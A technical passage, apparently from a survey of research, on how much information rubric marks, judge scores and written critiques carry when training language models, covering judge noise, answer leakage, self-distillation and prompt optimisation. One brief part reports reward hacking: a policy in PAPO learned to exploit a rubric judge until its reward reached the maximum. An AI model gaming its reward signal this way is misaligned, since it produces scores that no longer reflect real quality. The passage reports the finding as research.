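*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate until the algorithm assigns credit to tokens. A criterion's credit is its share of the total weight, multiplied by the difference between the response's mark and the group's pass rate on that criterion. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, and a response meets the one that 25 per cent of the group meets but misses the one that 75 per cent meets. Its credits are +0.375 and −0.375. Standard rubric training adds them to get zero, so the response provides no training signal.

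CoCA instead assigns each criterion's credit to the tokens that seem to matter for it. The policy processes its response again with the criterion in the prompt, and the method gives more of the credit to tokens where this changes the next-token probabilities most. Training can then make one part of the response more likely and another part less likely.

Such conflicts are common. For 55 per cent of the medical responses and 50 per cent of the science responses, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the response's overall advantage. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.3 per cent across seven benchmarks before training, 60.3 after standard rubric training and 64.5 with CoCA. When the experimenters moved the same token advantages to random positions, the average fell to 53.1, lower than before training. The gain therefore depended on which tokens received the credit,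 which the entropy of the marks doesn't measure.

*DRACO* (2026) has the judge cite the steps behind each mark and shifts credit towards those steps. But it never reverses the sign of the response's overall advantage, so it cannot reward one step and penalise another in the same response. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups criteria into capabilities and gives extra credit for the weakest one, but every token in a response still gets the same advantage.

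Losing the pattern of marks matters less if the target is the overall quality of the response. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the marks like exam answers. Each criterion has a difficulty and a *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with quality. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of marks, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can get different rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over GRPO with a weighted sum. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

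### Criteria that overlap

Real criteria are seldom independent. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that shows the full working has also applied the formula. Imagine 100 responses with these marks:

| | Shows the working | Doesn't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Doesn't apply it | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The formula mark has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the working mark 1 bit, which add up to 1.97 bits. The *joint entropy*, the uncertainty about both marks together, is only 1.36 bits, because just three patterns of marks occur, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Once the formula mark is known, the working mark adds only 0.39 bits.

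The number of criteria met also carries 1.36 bits here, because only one pattern gives a total of one, so summing loses no information. If the two criteria were independent and each equally likely to be met or missed, summing would reduce 2 bits to 1.5. The loss from summing depends on how much the criteria overlap, so the losses from overlap and summing must be calculated together.

Overlap in a real rubric can be measured from a matrix of marks with a row for each response and a column for each criterion. Counting whole patterns of marks rarely works. Sixteen responses can show at most 16 patterns, so the plug-in estimate cannot exceed 4 bits, even for ten independent criteria. A safer method takes the columns in order, conditions each one on the earlier column that predicts it best, and adds up the entropies. This requires only two-by-two tables like the one above, and with enough responses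 it gives an upper bound on the joint entropy. If ten criteria are each met half the time, and each after the first agrees with an earlier one 90 per cent of the time, the bound is 1 + 9 × 0.47, or 5.2 bits.

A forecaster can capture more complicated overlap, as it can for repeated attempts. Yazdani and colleagues used one to predict each mark from the criterion's text and the response's other marks. They report the probability that a criterion the response met gets a higher prediction than one it missed, which would be 50 per cent by chance. The forecaster reached 74.1 per cent using the text alone, because some criteria are recognisably harder than others. Adding the other marks raised this to 79.5 per cent, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

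The judge can also cause overlap. In a *halo effect*, a good overall impression raises every mark. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.26 between trait scores after removing differences in the essays' overall quality. If the errors in ten marks were correlated to that degree, averaging the marks would reduce noise only about as much as averaging three independent ones. When the models and two human raters scored the same traits, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human.

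*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes duplicate criteria, splits broad ones and sets the weights so that a cluster of correlated criteria doesn't count several times. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses, GPT-4o scored 55.6 per cent without a rubric and 42.9 per cent with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone. The improved rubrics raised accuracy to 70.0 per cent with equal weights and 73.3 per cent with the correlation adjustment, so most of the gain came from better criteria.

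### Criteria that nearly every response meets or misses

A criterion that 98 per cent of responses meet carries at most 0.14 bits per mark. If every response in a group meets the criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group mean removes that amount. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when its rubrics stopped distinguishing between responses, it was almost always because the policy had learned to meet every criterion, and very rarely because every response failed.

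A small run in *Autorubric* (2026), which used an average of 7.44 criteria per problem, shows the start of this. The mean score rose from 0.774 in the first epoch to 0.825 in the third. The highest possible entropy of the marks, before allowing for overlap between criteria, fell from about 5.7 to 5.0 bits per response.

Some methods give more weight to criteria on which responses differ. A comparison method in *RuACT* (2026) multiplies each weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that meets the criterion. A criterion that half the group meets then counts 50 per cent more than one that all or none meet. POW3R, a fuller version of this idea, averaged 61.1 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, slightly more than the 60.3 per cent for fixed weights. Shen and colleagues instead split any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses meet.

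Deleting a criterion because it carries few bits can be a mistake. If every response currently avoids a dangerous dose, the criterion for that adds no information now, but without it the reward would not change if the policy later started to recommend one. A criterion that no response meets may also be worth keeping, because it may describe what the policy needs to learn. For such criteria, Huang and colleagues generate half of the group's responses with extra guidance about the weak capability, so that some may succeed and be reinforced.

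Training can also use fewer marks without much loss. Yazdani and colleagues choose criteria by their *Fisher information*, a measure of how well a mark distinguishes slightly better from slightly worse responses. Their method used half as many marks as GRPO with every criterion marked, and stayed within 0.1 percentage points of it.

### Subtracting the judge's noise

A judge may mark the same response differently each time. Having the judge mark each response in a sample several times, with the same settings as in training, gives an estimate of this noise. If a response meets a criterion in a share q of the markings, its noise on that criterion is h(q) bits. The entropy of a single mark minus the average noise over the responses is an estimate of how much information the mark carries about the response.

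For example, if half of all marks are passes and two markings of the same response disagree 10 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of the responses might always get the same mark while the other 20 per cent get a coin flip. Noise then accounts for 0.2 bits of the 1 bit in each mark, which leaves 0.8. But if every response has the same small chance of getting a mark other than its usual one, the noise is 0.3 bits. The disagreement rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, so several markings per response are better than two. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a pattern closer to the first case when judges repeatedly compared the same pairs of responses. Many verdicts never changed, while some changed nearly half the time.

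For a whole rubric, the noise to subtract is the joint entropy of the marks on one fixed response. If the judge marks each criterion in a separate call, this is the sum of the entropies of the individual marks. If it marks them all in one call, the errors may be related, in which case using the sum would subtract too much.

### Errors that repeat

Repeated marking can't reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often judges gave the same verdict when they compared the same two responses again. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of 17 judges on one benchmark, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict 19 per cent of the time, which repeated marking in a fixed order would have missed.

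Varying the order and wording can expose some consistent errors, but finding the rest requires labels from a source we trust more than the judge. We can use these labels to estimate the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on each criterion, then put those rates into the formula for grader errors from the section on binary outcome rewards.

A second model is a poor substitute for such labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. Where Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been 50.3 per cent.

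In the same study, the most accurate judge on a sample of HealthBench criteria agreed with the majority of human raters 79.6 per cent of the time. If passes and fails were equally common, and the two kinds of error were too, a mark would carry 0.27 bits about the human label. An estimate based on repeated marking could still be close to 1 bit. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the raters, so 0.27 bits may underestimate the information a mark carries about true quality.

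Training can make a judge's consistent errors worse. In *PAPO* (2026), a judge scored the reasoning in maths solutions against a rubric, and the policy learned to exploit the scoring until the average reward reached the maximum of 1.0. When every solution gets the same score, the scores are perfectly repeatable but carry no information. Multiplying the rubric score by the result of an answer checker prevented this exploitation.

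A policy trained with a smaller judge can outscore one trained with a larger judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and another with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. From a starting rubric score of 0.232, the first policy reached 0.643 and the second reached 0.594.

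### The text of the rubric

The rubric's text contains information beyond the marks. The rubric for the bicarbonate question has about 180 words, so at around 1 bit per token its entropy is perhaps 200 to 300 bits, though much of that is phrasing or follows from the question. The text provides this information once per problem, however many responses the judge marks. Each response adds at most 7 bits from its seven marks.

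In standard rubric training, the policy never reads the rubric. It can learn about a criterion only by writing responses that differ on it and receiving different scores. The criterion's text gives a first dose of about 150 units. If none of the 16 responses suggests a dose near that, they all miss the criterion, and the rewards don't reveal the right figure. The same applies to anything else that only the judge reads. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give the judge source material from scientific documents that the policy never sees, so the policy can learn about that material only through the scores.

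Other methods use the rubric's text directly. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher for on-policy distillation. Only the teacher is given the rubric, and no judge marks the student's answers. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) trains a model to write a suitable rubric from the question alone. To the extent that a model can already do this, the rubric's text gives it no new information.

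Results with rubric-reading teachers conflict. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that such a teacher substantially outperformed rubric rewards on HealthBench. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training with one lowered the average score from 55.3 to 50.4 per cent, and adding one to rubric rewards lowered it from 60.3 to 56.7. Rubric quality may be part of the reason. HealthBench has physician-written rubrics, while Zhu and colleagues trained on the model-written ones from *Rubrics as Rewards*. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that hand-written rubrics work far better than generated ones.

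Zhu and colleagues offer another explanation. A teacher that reads the rubric may write better responses overall, but copying its preference for a particular token improves the reward only if that preference agrees with what earns marks. They found that the teacher and the marks pushed a token's probability in opposite directions about 49 per cent of the time. CoCA therefore uses the text only to decide which tokens a criterion concerns, and the marks to decide whether to make those tokens more or less likely. Its average fell from 64.5 to 54.2 per cent in a variant that gave more of the credit to tokens that became more likely once the policy had read the criterion, instead of to those where the next-token probabilities changed most overall.

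## Written critiques

A critic can write almost anything about an attempt, so a critique could in principle carry far more information than a score. The easiest estimate is a ceiling. A language model that has read the problem and the attempt gives every possible critique c some probability, and a compressor built on that model could store c in

−log₂ p(c | problem, attempt)

bits. This is the critique's *code length*. By the inequalities in the opening section, its average cannot be lower than the critique's mutual information with any target.

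In the ten-step solution from earlier, the equation is 3x − 2(x − 5) = 17, and the sign error in step 4 gives x = 27 instead of x = 7. In 100 tokens, a critic praises the clear layout, restates the equation, points out the sign error in step 4 and invites the model to try again. At 1 bit per token, the critique has a code length of 100 bits. But if the target is the location of the error, out of ten steps, and its type, out of eight, there are only 80 possibilities, and the critique can carry at most log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits, about them. The other 94 bits or so encode politeness, repetition and word choice.

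The 6.3-bit figure is also correct only if the learner considers all 80 possibilities equally likely. If it expects a sign error half the time and the other seven types equally often, the type carries 2.4 bits instead of 3. If it also puts a probability of 0.6 on the error being in step 4, the position carries 2.24 bits, and the total falls to about 4.6.

*Code length* is therefore a poor measure of what a critique teaches. *STRIDE* (2026), which trains models with written feedback on each step, defends this approach by pointing out that a binary reward carries at most 1 bit about the correction a solution needs. For text, the same reasoning only gives a higher upper bound on the information carried, and a page of random letters would have the highest bound.

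Even among sensible critiques, length doesn't consistently predict usefulness. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains critics whose comments help a model revise web pages. With the paper's own training method, the average score of the revised pages rose from 38.5 for the shortest critiques to 54.0 for the longest. The pattern was weaker or inconsistent for critics trained with other objectives. The experimenters did not control the critiques' length, so even the clear trend doesn't show that longer critiques caused better revisions.

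### Counting meanings instead of words

"Step 4 has the wrong sign" and "you lost a minus in line 4" differ in wording but tell the learner the same thing. Grouping paraphrases before computing the entropy removes this difference. One way to do it has three steps:

1. Ask the learner many times to predict what the critic will say about the attempt, and group the predictions by meaning. The entropy of these groups estimates the learner's uncertainty.
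2. Ask the critic for several critiques of the same attempt, and group those too. Their entropy estimates the critic's noise.
3. Subtract the noise from the uncertainty, and average over many attempts.

Suppose that, of 20 predictions, ten are of a sign error in step 4, five are of an error in step 7 and five are of no error. Their entropy is 1.5 bits. If 18 of the critic's 20 critiques identify the sign error and the other two share a different diagnosis, the noise is 0.47 bits. Subtracting it leaves about 1 bit. Sampling only from the critic would give the wrong result, because a critic that always gives the same correct diagnosis of an attempt has zero entropy for that attempt but may still give the learner a lot of information.

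The estimate depends on who judges whether two critiques mean the same thing. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a language model to turn human feedback into a checklist, usually of three to seven points. The model then extracts the separate claims from a generated critique and matches each to at most one point. With a claims, h points and M matches, the score is 2M / (a + h). A critique with four claims that matches three of five points scores 0.67. The score measures agreement with the human feedback, but it can't be read as bits because a claim the learner fully expected counts as much as a surprising one.

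*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025, first released as *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*) treats two hypotheses about a problem as equivalent if every possible piece of feedback fits both equally well. By analogy, a stricter rule is that two critiques mean the same if they leave the same candidate solutions open. Under this rule, "Wrong sign in step 4" and "−2 times −5 is +10" mean the same if the target is the position of the error, but not if the target is the corrected line and the learner can't do the multiplication. The meaning of a critique therefore depends on the target, so entropy over meanings has no definite value until the target is specified.

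### Counting the solutions a critique rules out

If a critique reduces 80 equally likely candidates to 5, it provides log₂(80/5) = 4 bits. Xu and colleagues build a theory on this kind of elimination, in which a verifier discards the hypotheses that the feedback so far contradicts. Their measure of difficulty, the *transfer eluder dimension*, is the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which every attempt is informative. An attempt is informative if two hypotheses can both fit the feedback on the earlier attempts but imply different rewards for the current one.

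They apply it to a hidden solution of L steps, each chosen from |S| options. For ten steps with eight options each, identifying the solution takes 30 bits. The last column below is the average information from a first attempt by a learner that guesses every step at random:

| Feedback | How the difficulty grows | With 8 options and 10 steps | Bits from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | \|S\|^L | about 1 billion | 0.00000003 |
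| Position of the first error | \|S\| · L | 80 | 0.62 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 10 | 3.4 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 30 |

The third column leaves out constant factors, so only the large differences are meaningful. The position of the first error carries less than 1 bit on average, yet it reduces the difficulty from a billion to 80. A pass-or-fail reward could carry up to 1 bit, but here it is almost certain to be a fail. The gap comes mostly from this predictability, and it would shrink for a model that already passes fairly often.

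Counting only the hypotheses that feedback rules out ignores evidence that makes a hypothesis unlikely without contradicting it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses heads and is right. This rules out only the first hypothesis, so counting the remaining hypotheses gives log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits. But heads is also five times as likely if the probability is 0.5 as it is if the probability is 0.1. If the three hypotheses started out equally likely, updating by Bayes' rule reduces the uncertainty by 0.93 bits.

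The theory can also make an easy problem look impossible. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the rewards of the others, the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite, even though the learner needs only one attempt. Xu and colleagues add that nobody can directly estimate this dimension for a language model, so it remains a tool for analysis.

Even an exact count of the bits in a critique doesn't determine how useful it is. In *Verification with Transfer*, Yueksel (2026) studies a learner that can submit complete answers to a checker and get hints from other sources. Finding a 10-bit answer with certainty can take 1,023 checks, and a well-chosen 6-bit hint reduces this to 15. A critic that gives the full answer 60 per cent of the time and otherwise says nothing also provides 6 bits on average, but in the remaining 40 per cent of cases the learner may still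 need 1,023 checks. Yueksel concludes that no single number, such as mutual information, can rank sources for every task.

The count also assumes that the learner can do the elimination. In Yueksel's experiments, a small transformer given a fixed amount of training used all the information in its hints when the hidden state had 5 dimensions and none of it when it had 11.

### Testing what the critique does for the model

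The estimate closest to training asks how much a critique helps the learner itself:

log₂ p(correct | problem, attempt, critique) − log₂ p(correct | problem, attempt).

The usable information in a written critique can be measured as the rise in the log-probability of a correct solution after the model reads the critique. To estimate this rise, we can let the model make many second attempts with and without the critique and compare how often they succeed. Scoring one reference solution instead would take less compute, but that solution's probability could rise just because the critique quotes its wording.

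Suppose a model that failed on the equation has a 10 per cent chance of success on a second attempt without feedback. We try four messages, and test each one again by leaving it in the prompt while the model solves a new equation with a minus sign in front of a bracket:

| Message | Success on this equation | Gain in bits | Success on a new equation | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 10% | – |
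| "Your answer is wrong" | 12% | 0.26 | 10% | 0 |
| "Check the sign in step 4" | 40% | 2.0 | 30% | 1.6 |
| "The answer is x = 7" | 90% | 3.2 | 10% | 0 |
| "Check the sign in step 4. The answer is x = 7" | 95% | 3.2 | 30% | 1.6 |

The critique that leaks the answer appears to carry 1.2 bits more than the plain remark about the sign. But the bare answer is almost as informative without any explanation, and on a new equation the leak adds nothing. The 3.2 bits are therefore a valid estimate of information about this equation's answer, but they overstate the information about the method. The bare answer is a useful control because, by the chain rule, a critique that contains it should get credit only for what it adds to the answer. On the original equation, it adds log₂(95/90), or 0.08 bits.

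Some experimenters remove leaks before measuring. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) masks any passage in a message that states the correct answer. This wouldn't catch "subtract 10 from 17", which gives away the answer without stating it, so a test on new problems is safer. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge model checked teachers' messages for leaks on two sets of tasks. Teachers that had seen the answer or a full solution leaked more often than those that had seen neither.

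Feedback messages that leak answers don't always change a study's conclusion. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compared several styles of feedback with and without such messages. The same style led to the most accurate revisions either way, but two of its advantages were no longer statistically significant when the leaking messages were excluded.

The gain can also be negative, because a critique can lead a model to abandon a correct solution. *CriticGen* (2026) had models revise answers after an evaluation. Mistral-7B improved 57 per cent of the answers and made 27 per cent worse. The paper's own trained model improved 73 per cent and made 7 per cent worse. Averaging over only the successful revisions would leave out the answers that got worse.

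### How much a sample can prove

Someone who reports that critiques carry hundreds of bits about a target has usually estimated the number from a sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that samples cannot support such a claim without further assumptions. Consider any method that takes N sample pairs and returns a lower bound on their mutual information, and require the bound to hold with 99 per cent probability whatever the true distribution. For N of at least 50, the method will, with at least 96 per cent probability, return no more than

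2 ln N + 5 nats,

where a nat is 1.44 bits. With 1,000 critiques, this is 27 bits. With a million, it is 47. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion critiques.

A sample of critiques gives little information about the critiques it does not contain. If a critic picked at random from 4 million texts, 1,000 critiques would usually all be different, as they would be if the critic had infinitely many texts to choose from. The entropy is 22 bits in the first case and could be unlimited in the second. A method that has to be right in both cases therefore cannot establish that the entropy is much more than 22 bits.

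The theorem does not affect claims of only a few bits, such as 6.3, or upper bounds such as code length. It also allows estimates that assume something about the distribution, for example that there are only 80 possible diagnoses.

For larger quantities of information, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies and subtracting. One language model predicts the critique from the problem and the attempt, and another predicts it from those plus the true diagnosis. If the average code length is 100 bits with the first model and 94 with the second, the estimate is 6 bits. But each code length is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates, so the difference can be too high or too low. If the first is 5 bits too high and the second is exact, the true value is 1 bit.

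### Who writes the critique

**A human** can supply evidence that exists nowhere else, such as what a reader wanted. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained judge models to write a critique and then pick the better of two responses. Some earned a reward only for the right choice, while others also earned a bonus if the choice was right and the critique was similar enough to a human's. After about 70 training steps, both models tested did consistently better with the bonus. Both groups had the same choices to learn, so the human text accounts for the gain. However, each human critique affected the weights only through a yes-or-no judgment of whether the model's critique resembled it.

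*LILO* (2025) compares written comments with numerical ratings and pairwise preferences in a search for the design a decision maker likes best. Comments led to better designs, especially early on, because one comment can describe preferences about many designs. The other kinds of feedback caught up as the number of trials grew, as one would expect if later comments mostly repeat earlier ones.

**A tool** such as a compiler or test suite adds almost no noise. One log in Hübotter and colleagues' work, described below, shows a division by zero in line 73 and the input that caused it. An ideal reasoner could derive the error from the program and the input, so the error message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it does add usable information for a model that cannot trace the program reliably. If the input comes from a hidden test, it is new evidence for both.

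A stronger model can diagnose errors that the learner can't find, but its judgments are noisy. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 reasons in writing about short stories and then scores them out of 100. Repeated scores for the same story have a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the stories' true quality had a standard deviation of 10 points, and both quality and scoring noise followed bell curves, a score would carry about 1.3 bits about quality, compared with a maximum of 6.7 bits for 101 possible scores.

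A critique written by **the learner itself** adds no outside evidence. If the learner writes the critique F from its own weights, the attempt and possibly some unrelated randomness, then I(F; T | A, K) = 0 for any target T. The critique can still add usable information. Substituting x = 27 back into the equation gives 37 instead of 17, so a model that checks its answer finds the mistake without help. Writing the critique takes extra computation, so a fair comparison would use the same amount for more attempts.

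In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models revise their answers up to five times in response to their own critiques. On maths problems, a model rewarded for critiques that led to correct revisions improved during revision about as much as a model without that reward. Also training the model to predict an outside critic's comments produced a significant further gain, which levelled off after a few rounds. The evidence behind the better self-critiques therefore came from the outside critic's comments during training.

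### Learning from revisions

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of a critique they keep, from those that train on the full text to those that reduce it to one number. It warns that models trained on full critiques may also learn to follow incorrect ones.

In many uses, a model has to answer without a critic. Song and colleagues show that reading critiques during training may not prepare it for this. In one of their baselines, a model attempts a problem, reads a critique and revises, and GRPO trains it on the rewards of both attempts. The model gets better at revising, but its first attempts often improve no more than with ordinary GRPO.

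Their first method therefore trains the model to produce the revision straight away:

1. The model attempts the problem, and a critic comments on the attempt.
2. The model writes a revision with the critique in its prompt.
3. Training makes the revision more likely as a response to the problem alone, in proportion to its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts.

The choice of baseline in step 3 matters. If 25 per cent of first attempts and all the revisions are correct, using the first attempts' average as the baseline gives every revision an advantage of 0.75. Using the revisions' own average would make every advantage zero, even though this is the case where the critiques worked best.

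The second method leaves the revisions alone and adds a training objective in which the model predicts the critique of its attempt. This provides a signal even when every attempt fails. The table shows the percentage of correct first attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Imitating revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
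| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains are large on two of the three puzzles and small on competition maths. Extra computation cannot explain most of the gains, because GRPO with critiques also generates revisions and runs a critic. Song and colleagues also ran the imitation method with every critique replaced by a sentence giving only whether the answer was correct. This version did clearly worse, so the content of the critiques contributes to the gain.

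It is less clear which part of the text helps. The critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner, and its critiques may have included solutions it worked out itself. The comparison cannot separate the effect of any such solutions from the effect of diagnosing the learner's mistakes.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) isolates the effect of the diagnosis better by varying only the critique and keeping the problems, the student's answers and the corrected answers the same. One version of the critique identifies the student's error, another is a real critique of an unrelated problem, and the third is a fixed sentence that calls the answer incorrect. An unrelated critique can be as long and specific as a relevant one but has no information about the error. On the GSM8K maths benchmark, models trained on the three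 versions scored 85.5, 85.6 and 85.7 per cent, respectively. Before this training, the model scored 85.3 per cent, so the benchmark was too easy to reveal a difference.

### Distilling the informed model

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, skip the revision. The model writes an attempt and receives feedback on it. The same model then rereads the attempt with the feedback in its prompt, and in this role acts as the teacher in on-policy distillation. The advantage of a token is

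log p(token | problem, feedback, earlier tokens) − log p(token | problem, earlier tokens).

This applies the log-probability test from above to every token of the attempt instead of to a correct solution. A token gets a negative advantage if the critique makes it less probable.

On 131 recent programming problems, this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Rereading an attempt takes much less time than writing one, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

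But the learner also received more feedback, and each token got its own advantage. To separate these two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This did worse than separate advantages but still better than GRPO, so both the additional feedback and the per-token advantages contributed.

The feedback itself had two parts: the log from the failed attempt and, where one existed, a correct solution that the model had written in the same group. The table shows accuracy after up to 60 training steps:

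| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Log only | 39.9% |
| Own correct solution only | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Using the log alone does no better than GRPO's final 41.2 per cent, but adding it to the model's own solutions raises the score by almost 6 points. The only outside evidence in those solutions is the verdict that they passed. On science and tool-use tasks with no logs, the method still averaged 70.2 per cent, against 66.6 for GRPO. Its advantage over GRPO therefore comes partly from the text and partly from making better use of pass-or-fail verdicts.

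This kind of teacher depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. The method did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but better with larger ones. It also lets the model start learning before its first success. On very hard programming problems, it found solutions with a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed.

### When the teacher knows too much

Answer leakage can also affect training, because a teacher that has seen the answer may prefer tokens that the student has no basis for choosing. *PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a student writes ten random bits and passes only if they are all the same, which happens once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and repeats it ten times, so it always passes. At every position, the teacher's choice carries 1 bit of information about the student's last bit. But the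 student can't see that bit in advance, and over many attempts the teacher prefers 0 and 1 equally often. The student can best imitate the teacher by choosing each bit at random, which it already does, so training changes nothing.

In practice, such a student may instead memorise which answer goes with which problem. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports a proof by Yang and colleagues that the student can never fully match a teacher whose choices depend on a hidden answer. The useful part of the signal dominates early in training, but the part specific to each answer dominates later, and the student then begins to memorise. *DOPD* (2026) similarly found in experiments that giving hidden information to only the teacher or only the student helped slightly at first and hurt performance later.

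*One Symptom, Three Levers* considers the final answer the riskiest information to show the teacher, because a teacher that knows the answer stops hesitating, and the student learns to skip reasoning it still needs. Hübotter and colleagues interpret their students' shorter responses as more efficient reasoning. The responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and more accurate. The accuracy supports their interpretation on the tasks they tested, but shorter responses alone would not show whether a student had become more efficient or had learned to skip steps it needed.

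*PaperGym* (2026) trains models to write research plans. Student models scored higher when their teacher had a rubric than when it had a reference answer, 14.16 to 13.08 on one test and 10.45 to 9.57 on another. On both tests, students scored lower when the teacher had both texts than when it had only the rubric, even though the two texts together contain at least as much information as the rubric alone.

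### Storing lessons in the prompt

A system can also learn from text without changing any weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve the instructions in a model's prompt:

1. The system runs on a few training problems and keeps the full record, including scores and any error messages or comments from the grader.
2. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
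3. If the new prompt scores better on the same problems, it joins a pool of candidates and gets a score on a validation set.
4. The next round starts from a candidate that did best on at least one validation problem.

With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per benchmark and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO was better only on the AIME 2025 competition, where it scored 38 per cent and GEPA scored 32 per cent. Comparing attempts favours GEPA somewhat, because the count leaves out the computation used to rewrite prompts.

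Ranking the methods by their upper limits on information would give the opposite order. A prompt of a few hundred tokens has a code length of a few hundred bits, so the system can't retain more than that from training. GRPO's 24,000 rewards could carry up to 24,000 bits even if each were only a pass or fail.

The main comparisons don't show how much of GEPA's gain comes from the written feedback, because none of them removes it and keeps the rest. One does show that the search matters. On four of the benchmarks, the average gain was 12.4 points with the selection rule in step 4, but 6.1 when every round started from the best candidate overall. Both versions used the same kind of feedback, so about half the gain depended on how the system chose between prompts.

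*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates adds at most log₂ N bits of information about the grader, or 5 bits for 32 candidates. It also notes that so little information can correspond to a large difference in score. GEPA makes many such choices and uses most of its attempts to compute the validation scores they are based on.

There is better evidence that the prompts contain real lessons about the tasks. Agrawal and colleagues gave the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model. Its average score rose by 9 points without further training.

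Extra computation explains more of the gain in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which also leave the model's weights unchanged. Their algorithm, HELiX, has a language model propose several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far, suggest the best action under each, and score every action under every hypothesis. If an action is best under every hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score. In Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX earned more reward than a baseline that read the same feedback but considered only one hypothesis and one action per turn.

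## Low-rank fine-tuning as evidence of information absorbed

A count of verdicts, marks or critiques measures how much information the feedback carries. Researchers study how much of it the weights retain by restricting how far the weights can change. If a model learns as well when only a very small part of it is trainable as when every weight can change, the information it needed to retain must fit into that small part.

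### How LoRA limits an update

The most common restriction is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the *rank*, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, which together form an *adapter*. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training can change 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters. At rank 1, the adapter can change every weight in the matrix, but the rows of BA must all be multiples of the same row.

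### Rank 1 is enough for maths rewards

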